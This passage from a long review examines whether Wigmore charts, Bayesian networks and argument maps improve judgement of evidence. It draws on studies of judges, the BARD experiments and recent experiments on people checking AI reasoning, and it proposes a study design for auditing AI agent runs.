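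All this evidence comes from one case and two modellers, who wrote both studies and judged their own networks. The studies show that these problems can occur even when experienced people build a network carefully, but not how often.

### Agreement among people who diagram arguments

Larger studies have measured agreement on argument maps and similar diagrams of texts, though not on Wigmore charts. They use statistics called kappa and alpha, which are 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By a common standard, a score of 0.8 or higher counts as reliable and one below 0.67 does not.

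Peldszus and Stede (2013), in *Ranking the annotators*, asked 26 students to diagram 23 German texts, each with only five segments. The students had half an hour to study the guidelines and about 45 minutes for the task. Their kappa for the complete diagram was 0.38. It rose to 0.69 among the six who were best at finding each text's main claim, so much of the disagreement came from weaker or less committed students. It remained difficult to distinguish attacks on a claim from attacks on the step between a reason and a conclusion. When one student marked an opponent's objection as an attack on the step, another agreed only 15% of the time and marked it as an attack on a claim 47% of the time. Prakken's method for weighing arguments relies on this distinction.

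Links can be harder to agree on than the claims they connect. In *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), three annotators reached an alpha of 0.81 for the parts of an argument but 0.58 for the links between them, partly because disagreements about the parts carried over. To limit this problem, *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), which covers Chinese court decisions, requires two annotators to divide up the text before they draw any links. If their divisions differ by more than 10%, they must redo that stage.

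Agreement was much higher in the study closest to checking AI output. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) diagrammed 31 reasoning chains from a model solving mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. Two people annotated each chain separately and reached an alpha of 0.89 for the type of each step and 0.92 for the links. This suggests that people can agree on how an AI model's written steps connect. But the annotators were four of the authors, and one of them had already divided every chain into steps. The diagrams also record only what the text contains. Someone drawing a Wigmore chart has to add the unstated generalizations, and someone building a network also has to judge how strong each link is. Two people could agree perfectly on the structure of the outage agent's report and still disagree about whether a failure minutes after a change is likely to be a coincidence.

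### The cost of charting a long chain

The robbery study gives a rough idea of how long this work takes. The idiom modeller spent 188 minutes on 24 variables, or about 8 minutes each. The scenario modeller spent 570 minutes on 52, or about 11 minutes each. If every step of a chain needed one variable, a 500-step chain would take

500 × 7.8 minutes = 65 hours, or

500 × 11 minutes = about 90 hours.

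This is a rough extrapolation from two people and one case. The estimate could be too high, because a step in an AI chain may be simpler than an item of evidence in a trial. It could also be too low, because the number of possible links grows faster than the number of variables. Fifty-two variables form 1,326 pairs, while 500 form 124,750. Leaving out the numbers would save some time, but reading and drawing alone took both modellers about 6 minutes per variable. At that rate, 500 steps would take roughly 50 hours.

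Chains this long are not unusual for hard problems. One model in Lee and colleagues' study averaged 456 steps on competition mathematics, although the researchers counted each sentence, and sometimes part of a sentence, as a step. At the same rates, a 30-step chain would take 4 to 5.5 hours. Even that may be too long for many uses. Legal professionals told Hampson and van Leeuwen that it might not be feasible to spend 5.5 hours reading and drawing during deliberations, as the scenario modeller did. French judges who tried a simplified chart also complained about the time it took.

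Hampson (2026), in *Combatting Bayesian Criticism*, therefore turns Mackor's idea of critical questions into a checklist that judges can use without building a network. Judges first identify the main hypothesis, its alternatives and the available evidence, then check for common mistakes such as ignoring the prior or overlooking dependence. An engineer could answer similar questions much faster than she could draw a network. But nobody has tested the checklist yet, and it deliberately omits one numerical mistake, underestimating the combined strength of several independent items.

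The other way to save time is to chart only the steps on which the conclusion depends. If those were 50 of the 500, the work would take about 6.5 to 9 hours. Lee and colleagues offer some support for this. They used AI models to diagram another 1,260 chains and judge which steps were wrong, and found that most of the wrong steps in reasoning models did not feed into the final answer. The reasoning models also went back to check a recent step about 19 times per chain. Someone who charts every step will therefore spend much of their time on claims the model later corrected or never used.

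Working down from the answer to find the important steps is fairly safe for a mathematical derivation, where an abandoned attempt usually doesn't matter. It is riskier for a diagnosis. One condition on the engineer's chart is that nothing else explains the outage, and evidence against that may be in a line of inquiry that the agent dropped and never mentioned again. She would also have to check the abandoned inquiries, at least for rival causes.

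For an important decision, two people could each list the steps they consider decisive and compare lists before drawing anything, as the Chinese guidelines require annotators to agree on the pieces first. A step that only one person listed is worth discussing. If they settle on 20 steps, each person would need about three hours to draw the network.

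## Whether charts and training improve judgement of evidence

Spending three hours drawing a chart is worthwhile only if the engineer then judges the agent's conclusion better than she would have after three hours of rereading it. Few studies test anything like this, and they measure different things. Some test whether people understand a statement about evidence that somebody else has written, others test whether people reason more carefully while they draw a chart, and only a few test whether people reach more accurate conclusions. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on another. An engineer could understand every arrow on a chart and still accept a false conclusion, or discover a shared sensor while drawing and then misjudge how much it matters.

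### Fifteen French magistrates

Leclerc and colleagues came closest to testing the Wigmore chart with working judges, in a project with the French national school for magistrates between 2018 and 2020. They obtained the complete files of two real criminal cases and designed a simpler version of the method. The judge lists the evidence, groups it under relevant facts, and groups those under five to ten "decisive facts", then reaches a verdict by considering only the decisive facts. The researchers changed some terms because words such as "probandum" baffled the judges.

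Fifteen magistrates attended training sessions in the autumn of 2019. Before the first session, each read the file on a man the researchers call Lambert, whose neighbour had accused him of a stabbing. Two thirds thought he was guilty, and one third thought the evidence was too weak. One court had convicted him, and the appeal court had acquitted him. The researchers taught the method using their own chart of the case. At the second session, the magistrates applied the method to the case of Caro, a hotel chambermaid accused of stealing a watch worth €30,000 from a guest's room.

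The researchers observed that judges normally collect points for the prosecution and the defence in two lists, without connecting them. Charting made them compare items that bore on the same fact. For example, Caro said she had gone back to the room to close a window, which investigators estimated would take 25 seconds. A police summary of the corridor camera footage said she had stayed for two minutes, but a detailed log of the same footage suggested she had been inside for only 18 seconds, which made her explanation plausible.

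Charting also separated what the police had found from what they had inferred. Caro's phone contained very few text messages. The police concluded that she had deleted some, and from this that she was hiding her guilt. The first inference relies on a generalization about how much 19-year-olds use their phones, and the second on one about why people delete messages. Leclerc and colleagues also found the chart useful for writing judgments, especially acquittals for lack of evidence, which judges find hard to explain. In Caro's case, for example, there was direct evidence that she had entered the room but none that she had taken the watch.

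The magistrates nevertheless felt the method did not suit their daily work. Even simple cases could produce a list of more than 100 items, and French courts received about 607,000 criminal cases in 2019 that prosecutors had not settled by negotiation. Leclerc and colleagues are pessimistic about using it routinely.

They also found that the chart had no good place for missing evidence. The police never found the knife in the Lambert case. A neighbour had seen somebody leave the building and get into a green car, but the police did not follow this up. Some of the magistrates and the appeal court thought that this gap should count in Lambert's favour, but the chart did not show it. This is partly a weakness of the simplified method, which finds its decisive facts by grouping what is already in the file. Someone who starts from the conditions that the conclusion requires, as Anderson, Schum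 and Twining recommend, would have to write down that nobody else stabbed the victim and then look for evidence to support it.

Several magistrates complained that the Lambert chart was biased. It had six decisive facts for the prosecution and three for the defence, two of which the researchers had marked as doubtful. One entry read that the defendant "may have been present at the time of the act". A judge objected that the defendant either was present or was not, and should get the benefit of the doubt if nobody could prove that he was. Leclerc and colleagues accept that choosing and wording the decisive facts is subjective, and that the method does little to change this. The complaints concerned a chart the researchers had drawn, so they don't show whether the judges' own charts were biased. They do suggest that a chart makes a slanted selection easier to challenge, since the judges could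 point to the entries they disliked.

All these benefits are improvements that the judges and their teachers saw in how people reasoned while charting. No control group spent the same time studying the files without a chart, and a careful reader might have noticed without one that the two camera records disagreed. Leclerc and colleagues don't report whether any magistrates changed their verdict on Lambert.

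### Reading somebody else's likelihood ratio

An engineer who receives a finished analysis first has to understand it, which can be difficult even if the analysis is a single sentence stating a likelihood ratio. For *Bijkans begrepen?* (2009), De Keijser, Elffers and colleagues sent two invented forensic reports to Dutch criminal judges, defence lawyers and staff of the Netherlands Forensic Institute. One report compared tape from a robbery with a roll from the suspect's home, and stated that the findings were slightly more likely if the tape came from that roll than from another. The other compared camera images of a street robber with a photograph of the suspect, and stated that the findings were much more likely if both showed the same person than if they showed different people. For each report, readers judged whether seven statements expressed its conclusion correctly.

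The 118 judges and 69 lawyers got an average of 4.3 of the seven statements right, where random guessing would average 3.5. The 99 members of the institute's staff, whose colleagues write such reports, averaged 5.2.

The prosecutor's fallacy caused the most errors. More than 80% of the judges and lawyers accepted a statement that the suspect's roll was the more likely source of the tape, or that the suspect was more likely than anybody else to be the man on camera. Among the institute's staff, 58% made this mistake about the tape and 63% about the face. As with Fred's DNA match on the island, a finding can be strong evidence against a suspect even when he is probably not the source.

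De Keijser and colleagues asked everyone to put the conclusion in their own words before showing them the statements. Many had already committed the fallacy at that point, so the statements did not simply trick them into it. One person wrote only "It is him". Most respondents also believed they understood the reports well, so they had no reason to ask for help.

These results need some caution because only 19% of the lawyers and 45% of the judges who received the questionnaire returned it, and the study did not examine whether misunderstanding a report leads to a different verdict. A Bayesian network might prevent this mistake because it calculates the posterior probability, which most readers wrongly thought the report had given them. But the reader would then have to notice which prior the modeller had used.

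Understanding a report is also different from noticing that it is wrong. In *The impact of institutional authority on forensic evidence evaluation*, De Roo, Stevens and de Poot (2026) asked 133 criminal justice professionals to assess one sound forensic report and one unsound one. On average, their assessments did not differ significantly between the two. The study measured accuracy, because the researchers knew which report was unsound. The participants used no chart, so the result shows how much room there is for improvement but not whether charting would help.

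### Building networks for problems with known answers

The strongest evidence that one of these methods makes conclusions more accurate comes from BARD, the software for group reasoning with Bayesian networks. An American intelligence research agency funded its development. Each team member first works alone on a step, such as choosing the variables, then sees and discusses the others' work. At the end, the team submits one written report.

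*Individuals vs. BARD* describes an experiment in which 256 people began work on three invented problems over five weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 198 of them to 25 teams that used BARD after two hours of online training. The other 58 worked alone with ordinary office software. One problem tested explaining away. Another tested dependent evidence, where a second source adds less than it seems to, as with the two monitoring reports in the outage case. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for the reasons behind them. Nobody told them which reports came from BARD teams, and the scores did not change noticeably when the researchers disguised some reports as the other group's.

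The teams did much better on all three problems. The paper measures the difference in standard deviations of the control group's scores, a standard deviation being a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. The teams' advantage was 1.6 standard deviations on the first problem, 2.2 on the one about explaining away, and 1.4 on the one about dependent evidence. An earlier experiment by the same project had compared individuals using BARD with individuals using a word processor:

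| | Individuals using BARD | Teams using BARD |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of points with BARD | 48% | 41% |
| Average share of points in the control group, all working alone | 32% | 17% |
| Difference in standard deviations | 0.8 | 1.7 |

The team experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from the networks, because it compared teams with individuals. On average, about five members of each team were active each week. If five people each wrote a report without software, and the group could recognize and submit the best one, that report would score about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, assuming scores are normally distributed. Teamwork alone could therefore explain much of the difference, although real groups don't always recognize their best report.

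The experiment with individuals avoids this problem, so its smaller difference of 0.8 is better evidence for the networks themselves. BARD also reminds people what to include in a report, which could improve their written justifications without improving their judgement. When the researchers ignored the justifications and counted only the answers to explicit questions, the difference rose to 1.4.

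*Individuals vs. BARD* cautiously suggests that working in teams explains why the difference doubled from one experiment to the other. The scores in the table only weakly support this. The teams scored slightly lower than the individuals with BARD, and the difference grew because the second control group did much worse than the first. The individuals in the earlier experiment came from a university's pool of volunteers, worked in a laboratory and could earn substantial bonuses for good answers, so the two groups may have differed in ability and effort.

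A more important limit is that the problems supplied all the probabilities. This gave each problem a correct answer, but it also removed the task that critics of whole-case analysis consider hardest, which is estimating those probabilities. The experiments support the advocates' claim that people combine given numbers more accurately with a network than without one, but they don't show that people can choose good numbers for a witness's honesty or for a coincidence. The researchers call for tests in which participants estimate the probabilities themselves.

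The researchers also expected BARD's advantage to grow when they added evidence to a problem and made it harder. It grew only slightly on the problem about explaining away, and they detected no increase on the problem about dependent evidence. The results therefore give little basis for predicting how much a network would help with a 50-variable case.

About half the participants in both groups dropped out before the end, even though they were paid. The researchers argue that the dropout probably did not favour the teams. The intelligence agency had planned a larger test of BARD and three other systems, mostly with unpaid volunteers, but stopped it without obtaining useful data because so many people left. In that test, dropout tended to be higher for systems that required longer training. A company that asks busy engineers to learn a charting method could have the same difficulty.

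### Training people to reason better without a chart

Teaching people to recognize common mistakes would take less time than having them chart every case. Dahlman's *Training Legal Fact-Finders to Recognize Probabilistic Fallacies* (2025) discusses this kind of training. His *A systematic account of probabilistic fallacies in legal fact-finding* (2023) organizes the fallacies that such training could cover, and Hampson based her checklist for judges on that list.

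In one of her examples, a Swedish case from 2019, a court convicted a man of murdering his girlfriend, who had been found dead in a bathtub. An appeal court later overturned the verdict. Suicide is far more common than homicide in Sweden, and the first court may not have given this enough weight. A judge using the checklist would have to consider how common each explanation was before turning to the evidence against the man. The judge would then start from a more realistic prior, though the evidence could still favour the rarer explanation.

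General instruction may not be enough. The control group in the BARD team experiment took a course on good reasoning and common errors. The researchers also showed them pen-and-paper methods that could solve every problem exactly, and went through model solutions after the first two problems. The group still earned only 17% of the points. The experiment had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, and the marking scheme made high scores difficult. Even so, having the chance to learn a method evidently wasn't enough to make people use it well.

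The Dutch forensic staff understood likelihood ratios better than the judges did, perhaps because of their training or because people who are good with numbers choose that work. Yet most of them still committed the prosecutor's fallacy, which is another warning that training may not be enough. A checklist may help more than a course because it shows people the question when they need it.

Another technique that takes little effort is to make people write down reasons on both sides, which is also part of drawing a Wigmore chart. *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts* (Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of this with 239 professional and 372 lay judges at Swedish courts. The judges read an invented case and assessed whether an eyewitness's previous conviction was relevant to his credibility. Both groups showed little bias on average, so the case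 was a poor test of the technique. An engineer who has already accepted an agent's explanation may have a much stronger bias.

Longer training with diagrams seems to improve general reasoning. *Individuals vs. BARD* cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz of studies of university courses. At best, a one-semester course using argument maps raised students' scores on critical-thinking tests by about 0.6 standard deviations more than other courses did. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average student on such a course would score higher than about 73% of students on other courses.

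That is a substantial improvement, but it came from months of practice with argument maps, not Wigmore charts. The tests also measured students' general skills, not whether they reached the right conclusion about a large body of evidence. The result gives a company a reason to train people who will check AI reasoning for years, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an engineer should draw a chart for a single check.

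### Why few studies measure accuracy

To measure accuracy, researchers need to know the right answer, and in real criminal cases they seldom do. In the Lambert case, a chart that persuaded more magistrates to acquit would have moved them closer to the appeal court's verdict and further from the first court's, but neither verdict proves what happened. Even a reliable confession years later would not fully settle which magistrates had judged well, because a court can be right to acquit a guilty person if the evidence is too weak. Similarly, an AI agent can name the true cause of an outage without good grounds for it.

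A company could test charting on old outages whose causes engineers later established beyond serious doubt. Participants would get only the records available at the time and an agent's explanation, which would be right in some cases and wrong in others. Half the participants would chart the explanation before accepting or rejecting it, and the other half would spend the same time rereading it and searching the records. The company could then count how many decisions were correct and, separately, how many were well supported.

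Such a test would need many decisions to detect a modest benefit. Suppose people make the right decision 80% of the time without a chart and 90% of the time with one. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 200 independent decisions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At three hours per decision, this would take about 1,200 hours in total. If charting raised accuracy from 60% to 90%, about 30 decisions in each group would be enough. The French study, with 15 magistrates and two cases, could not have detected a modest improvement even if somebody had known the right verdicts.

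## Whether charts help people catch errors in AI reasoning

Accuracy is easier to measure in studies of how people check AI reasoning than in studies of trials, because researchers can choose puzzles with known answers, have an AI model explain them, and make sure that some of the explanations are wrong. Several groups have done this since 2025 to compare ways of displaying AI reasoning, but none tested a Wigmore chart. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, which used argument maps.

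### The same reasoning as text and as a map

Graphionale is a program that turns an AI model's rationale, its written justification for an answer, into an argument map. Ten people helped design it by trying an early version and sketching improvements. They complained that boxes full of sentences were no quicker to read than text, and that dragging a large map around was exhausting. In the finished version, each box contains only a few words and shows the full sentence when the reader points at it. Colours and line styles distinguish support from objection, and readers can open or close branches.

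The language model GPT-5.4 makes a map from a question and an answer by writing out the premises, the intermediate conclusions and the links between them. It also turns the finished map into ordinary text with headings and bullet points. Because the map and the text contain the same claims, any difference in how well people judge them should come from the format.

The experiment involved 204 adults in the United States, recruited online. Of these, 107 solved verbal puzzles, such as working out the order of seven objects from clues or keeping track of seven objects as people swapped them. The other 97 solved visual puzzles, finding the missing picture in a grid. Within each group, about half saw rationales as maps and half as text. Participants answered each of 15 puzzles on their own, read the rationale, and could then change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales argued for a wrong answer,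 and four of those five were for hard puzzles.

Wang and colleagues measured over-trust as the share of wrong rationales that people followed. Error correction is the share of wrong rationales that people rejected in favour of the right answer. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower each figure was with the map than with the text:

| Measure | Verbal puzzles | Hard verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
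|---|---|---|---|
| Followed a wrong rationale | −14 | −20 | No clear difference |
| Rejected a wrong rationale and chose the right answer | +13 | +18 | −23 |
| Rejected a right rationale | No clear difference | No clear difference | +19 |

On hard verbal puzzles, the map led people to reject about 20 percentage points more of the wrong rationales than text did, and they usually went on to find the right answer.

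Wang and colleagues found no benefit on easy verbal puzzles and concluded that a map helps only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That may be true, but each person saw only one easy puzzle with a wrong rationale. If the overall over-trust figure weights easy and hard puzzles equally, as is usual in such analyses, the map also reduced over-trust by about 9 points on the easy puzzle. The experiment was too small to tell whether this reduction was a real effect.

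The map may also have had a cost on hard verbal puzzles. Four of the ten hard rationales were wrong, so following 19.9 points fewer of them should have increased the share of sound decisions by 0.4 × 19.9, or 8.0 points. The actual increase was 5.7 points, which was not quite statistically significant. The difference implies that people with the map rejected about 4 points more of the right rationales. If a share w of all rationales is wrong, the change in sound decisions is

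19.9w − 3.8(1 − w),

which is positive only if w is above about 16%. If an AI agent is wrong 5% of the time, the map would reduce the share of sound decisions by 2.6 points. The 3.8 figure is imprecise and could be due to chance. A company might also accept several needless second looks to catch one serious error. But an experiment in which a third of the rationales are wrong makes any display that encourages suspicion look better than it would in ordinary use.

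### Who benefited, and why the effect reversed

People preferred the format they did worse with. On verbal puzzles, they rated the map about three quarters of a point lower than text for satisfaction and usability on a seven-point scale, and found it more demanding. On visual puzzles, they found the map more satisfying, engaging and helpful, although they made worse decisions with it. A company that chose a display based on its engineers' preferences could easily choose the wrong one.

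The benefit on verbal puzzles came mostly from people who enjoy effortful thought, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. The map reduced over-trust by about 20 points among those who scored high on a four-question test of this trait, but made no reliable difference among those who scored low. Splitting the participants this way leaves small groups, but the link with over-trust also appeared in an analysis that used the full range of scores. In that analysis, people who enjoyed thinking also rejected more correct rationales when they had the map. It seems to have made them more sceptical in general as well as better at spotting mistakes. Professional auditors may resemble this group, though nobody has checked.

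Wang and colleagues attribute the reversal between verbal and visual puzzles to how well the diagram matches the problem. For a verbal puzzle, each box in the diagram is a claim the reader can check against the clues, and each line is an inference. For a visual puzzle, the reader has to translate shapes into sentences and back while keeping the picture in mind. Participants asked for highlights on the pictures themselves, which fits this explanation.

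The researchers add that the map gave people a false sense of understanding on visual puzzles, where they spent 28 seconds per puzzle with the map and 37 with the text. This explanation fits the results less well. A false sense of understanding should make people accept wrong rationales, but the clearest change was that they rejected more right ones. It seems more likely that they could not connect the map to the picture and so judged both right and wrong rationales badly.

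The errors in the maps suggest another reason. Before the experiment, two people checked 180 generated maps, 120 for right answers and 60 for wrong ones. Only five had a structural fault, which in each case was too many links. Among the maps for right answers, 13% had unnecessary steps and 8% made claims about small visual details that nobody could confirm from the picture. The maps for wrong answers contained these errors:

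| Error | Maps for wrong answers | Where it was most common |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong conclusion from valid evidence | 30 of 60 | Verbal puzzles |
| False or invented evidence | 26 of 60 | Visual puzzles |
| Missing evidence | 10 of 60 | No clear pattern |

Some maps had more than one of these errors, and almost none of the maps for right answers had any. The wrong rationales in the experiment had a similar distribution of errors. A map makes it easy to spot a conclusion that doesn't follow from the boxes beneath it, which was the typical error in verbal puzzles. But readers have to look at the picture itself to tell whether a box misdescribes it.

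The same difference matters for AI agents. A map may expose the mistake if an agent infers too much from a log entry, but if the agent has misread the entry, the map will look sound until someone checks the log.

The experiment is good evidence that an argument map can help people catch errors in short verbal reasoning, but it doesn't address most of the problem of checking long chains. The puzzles contained every fact that people needed, whereas the engineer who checked the outage had to find out where the times in two monitoring reports came from. The participants were not experts, and they spent an average of 47 minutes on the whole study. GPT-5.4 wrote each rationale to justify an answer it had already received. An agent's chain contains abandoned attempts, tool results and corrections, which somebody has to organize before a map can look as tidy as Graphionale's. The experiment compared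 a map with text that was already well organized, so it doesn't show how much either would improve on the original chain.

### A better diagram or just a better layout

In an experiment on mathematics, a graph was better than plain text both for judging AI solutions and for finding the mistake. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had 125 American undergraduates check solutions to school-level word problems, each four to seven steps long. Each student saw ten solutions in one of four formats:

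| Format | Correct judgement of the solution | Found the wrong step | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 65 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 58 seconds |

The graph shows how each number in the solution comes from earlier numbers. It is closer to a flow chart than to an argument map because it doesn't show objections.

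All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text but did not differ significantly from one another. They also included other aids, such as a summary of the problem and a separate colour for each quantity, so the results can't show whether the graph helped or whether better-designed text would have worked as well.

Nine of the ten solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong without reading it would have scored 90%, higher than the average for any of the formats. The scores for finding the wrong step are better evidence, because a student can't locate a mistake just by assuming there is one. But each student saw only one correct solution, so the experiment provides very little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced set of 18 solutions would have tired the students.

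More structure did not help people find errors in an experiment that compared only text formats. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 explain the same problems in six ways. Some explanations went straight through the steps, some began with a plan, and others broke the problem into smaller questions. Fifty participants looked for errors planted in some of the explanations. With plain steps, they found the wrong step 95.5% of the time and raised a false alarm on 7.7% of the correct explanations. The figures were 90.5% and 20.8% with smaller questions, and 57.1% and 19.2% with a plan. Slightly more participants still preferred the plan to the plain steps.

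These differences are based on few judgements, because each participant searched for errors in only one problem, shown in all six formats. A false-alarm rate of 7.7% corresponds to 2 in 26, and 20.8% to 5 in 24, so the gap could reflect only three more false alarms. Participants could also compare the six versions, which someone checking a real chain usually can't do.

The comparison is least informative for multi-hop reasoning, the kind that matters most here. The experiment included multi-hop questions, but the researchers planted errors in them for only two of the more structured formats. The 95.5% for plain steps comes entirely from arithmetic and logic problems, so it does not show that plain steps are best for finding errors in multi-hop reasoning.

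The result is still compatible with the one for Graphionale, because Wang and colleagues changed only how the claims were presented, whereas Lim and colleagues had the model write a different explanation for each format. An explanation that states a plan and then carries it out gives the reader more statements to check, and more that may look suspicious without being wrong. Someone who wants to improve a chain could keep its content and make its links visible, without asking the model for a more elaborate explanation.

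Lim and colleagues also asked participants which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement was poor in every format, with an alpha of at most 0.37, even though the explanations averaged only about four steps. An engineer choosing only the decisive steps of a 500-step chain to chart would face a much harder task. Experts may agree more, but the result strengthens the case for having two people choose the steps separately.

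### When an explanation persuades

Displaying the reasoning can also make people accept an answer without helping them judge it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. They chose participants who had finished high school and could follow the explanations but would rarely be able to solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

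| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| The model's full reasoning chain | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the chain | 66% | 51% |
| An argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw the full reasoning chain accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones, so their decisions improved overall. But they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and catching those is the task that matters most to a checker. Participants who said a chain had helped them understand how the model reached its answer accepted the answer 87% of the time, although only half of all the answers were right. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning chains persuade people without informing them, which is slightly harsher than their figures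 suggest.

Adding arguments on both sides was the only change that clearly moved both figures in the desired direction, but the evidence for a real effect is weak. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the drop from 54% to 47% is about seven judgements and could easily be chance. The idea deserves a larger test because Anderson, Schum and Twining also ask anyone drawing a Wigmore chart to build the strongest argument for each side. In this experiment an AI model wrote both arguments, so the reader needed much less effort than drawing a chart would take.

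*Explaining Too Much?* (2026) reports an experiment with less favourable results for full chains. A verbose chain from an openly available model made people perform worse than showing them the answer alone. Summaries raised people's trust without improving their performance. In every condition, people greatly overestimated how well they had done. The tasks and models differed from those in the exam study, so the two results can both be right. Neither result gives a company grounds to assume that an engineer who has read an agent's chain has checked it.

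The tone of a rationale can matter as much as its content. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people decide whether to accept an AI model's answers to factual questions. Participants accepted 94% of answers with a correct rationale and 86% with a flawed one, a difference of 8 points. They accepted 96% when the rationale ended with a sentence expressing confidence and 84% when it ended with one expressing doubt, a difference of 12 points. Whether the rationale appeared at once, after a delay or only on request had no significant effect.

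An answer can be right even if its rationale is flawed, so these acceptance rates don't measure accuracy. In the researchers' example, the model states that Miami is in California, then correctly answers that it is not on the West Coast. A reader could sensibly accept that answer while rejecting the reasoning. Still, the influence of tone is a point in favour of a Wigmore chart's key list, which contains propositions such as "The change took effect at 14:02" and omits statements about how sure the agent feels. Nobody has tested whether this protects readers from being swayed by tone.

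Pang and colleagues built Hippo, a program that displays a model's chain of reasoning as a tree of topics, which users can add to, change or delete before the model answers. Sixteen people reported more control, a better grasp of the model's assumptions and more confidence in their decisions than with an editable text version. The decisions had no right answer, so the study couldn't measure whether the extra confidence was justified. An early version of Hippo stopped at every box for confirmation. This demanded too much attention, so the researchers limited the stops to points where the model needed information from the user. Engineers would probably also tire of approving every box on a chart of a long run.

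### Where the experiments disagree

The experiments agree that showing more reasoning isn't enough, but they disagree about structure and about whether people know what helps them:

| Experiment | Material | Wrong items | What worked best | Did people favour it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Verbal puzzles | 5 of 15 | Argument map | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Visual puzzles | 5 of 15 | Text | No |
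| Zhou and colleagues | School mathematics | 9 of 10 | Graph, but not clearly better than the other interactive formats | Mostly |
| Lim and colleagues | Arithmetic, logic and multi-hop questions | Some of the six versions of each problem | Plain steps | Slightly more chose the plan |
| Palod and colleagues | Entrance exam problems | 4 of 8 | Arguments for and against, perhaps by chance | No, they found a one-sided argument more helpful |

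The findings conflict partly because the researchers measured different things. Finding a planted arithmetic mistake requires close reading of every step, and a graph that connects the numbers may help with that. Deciding whether to trust an answer to an exam problem one can't solve is mostly a judgement about credibility, which tidy presentation can distort. An engineer auditing an AI agent has to do both, since she must notice when a conclusion doesn't follow and decide how far to trust reports she can't fully verify.

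The Graphionale result is the strongest evidence on charting because the experiment isolates the effect of the diagram and measures accuracy on both right and wrong rationales. It supports a limited use of argument maps, for verbal arguments that are hard to follow and for readers willing to work through them. A Wigmore chart might help more because it includes generalizations and links to evidence, or it might help less because it has more boxes and takes longer to read. The experiments don't show which effect would be larger.

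### The missing experiment

Nobody has compared expert auditors using a chart with expert auditors using text, given equal time, on long, real chains of AI reasoning. Conklin and North are planning the closest study. They will compare ordinary chat, chat with the raw reasoning, and a workspace that uses text and graphs to link each claim to its source. Some of the AI advice will be wrong, and the researchers will separately count how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. They also want to test whether people can correct an early assumption that later answers have reused, which is a central difficulty with long chains. But the participants will be general chatbot users doing short, well-defined tasks, and the workspace doesn't include a Wigmore chart.

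A test of charting should use agent runs that are several hundred steps long and whose correct conclusions the researchers already know. To plant an error, they could change an early step and let the agent continue. If they only edited one line of a finished run, later steps would contradict it, and an auditor could find the error that way. The planted errors should include misread records, omitted evidence, one source counted as two, and conclusions that don't follow. Some runs should contain only harmless errors in abandoned attempts, so that researchers can also identify auditors who reject good work.

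The researchers would assign auditors at random to four groups and give everyone the original records and three hours per run:

| Group | What the auditors get | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chain only | The agent's chain as it stands | The starting point |
| Organized text | The argument, set out in text made from a Wigmore chart | Whether tidying the chain helps |
| Finished chart | The same Wigmore chart, drawn by someone who doesn't know whether the run contains an error | Whether the diagram adds anything |
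| Own chart | The agent's chain and time to draw a Wigmore chart | Whether drawing helps more than reading |

The three hours include any time spent drawing. Training should also last the same time in every group, so auditors who don't learn to draw charts could practise with a checklist of common errors.

Each auditor would accept or reject the agent's conclusion, identify any step that went wrong, give a reason and state how confident they were. Researchers should report missed errors and false alarms separately, so that a company can work out the result for the rate at which its own agents make errors.

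Suppose auditors accept half of the faulty conclusions when they see the chain alone, and a chart lowers this to 30%, a drop as large as the one on hard verbal puzzles. By the standards used in the test on old outages, each group would need about 90 decisions on faulty runs. With an equal number of sound runs, the work would take 540 hours per group, or almost 2,200 in total. If each auditor judged several runs, more decisions would be needed, because one person's decisions tend to resemble one another.

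False alarms would be harder to measure, because detecting a rise in their rate from 10% to 14% would take about 1,000 sound runs in each group. A simpler study could leave out the group that draws its own charts and use the hours saved to give the other groups more sound runs. It would show whether a finished chart is worth reading, but not whether an engineer should spend three hours drawing one.

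## Whether AI models can draw and weigh the charts

Human modellers needed about six minutes per variable just to read a verdict and draw a network. An AI model can draft a chart far faster, so an engineer might only check the draft. This saves time only if checking a draft is much less work than making one, which depends on how often the model gets the links wrong. GPT-5.4 made few structural mistakes in the argument maps for Graphionale, but those maps covered short puzzles, which are easier to chart than a case file or a long AI run.

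### Wigmore charts from case papers

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*, come closest to automating the Wigmore chart. They took 453 cases from a Chinese court website and made a simplified chart of each, with evidence at the bottom, intermediate facts above it and the ultimate probandum at the top. The charts also state the generalizations behind the links. A language model drafted the charts, and trained workers corrected them. They then tested how well various models could reproduce each chart from the text of its case.

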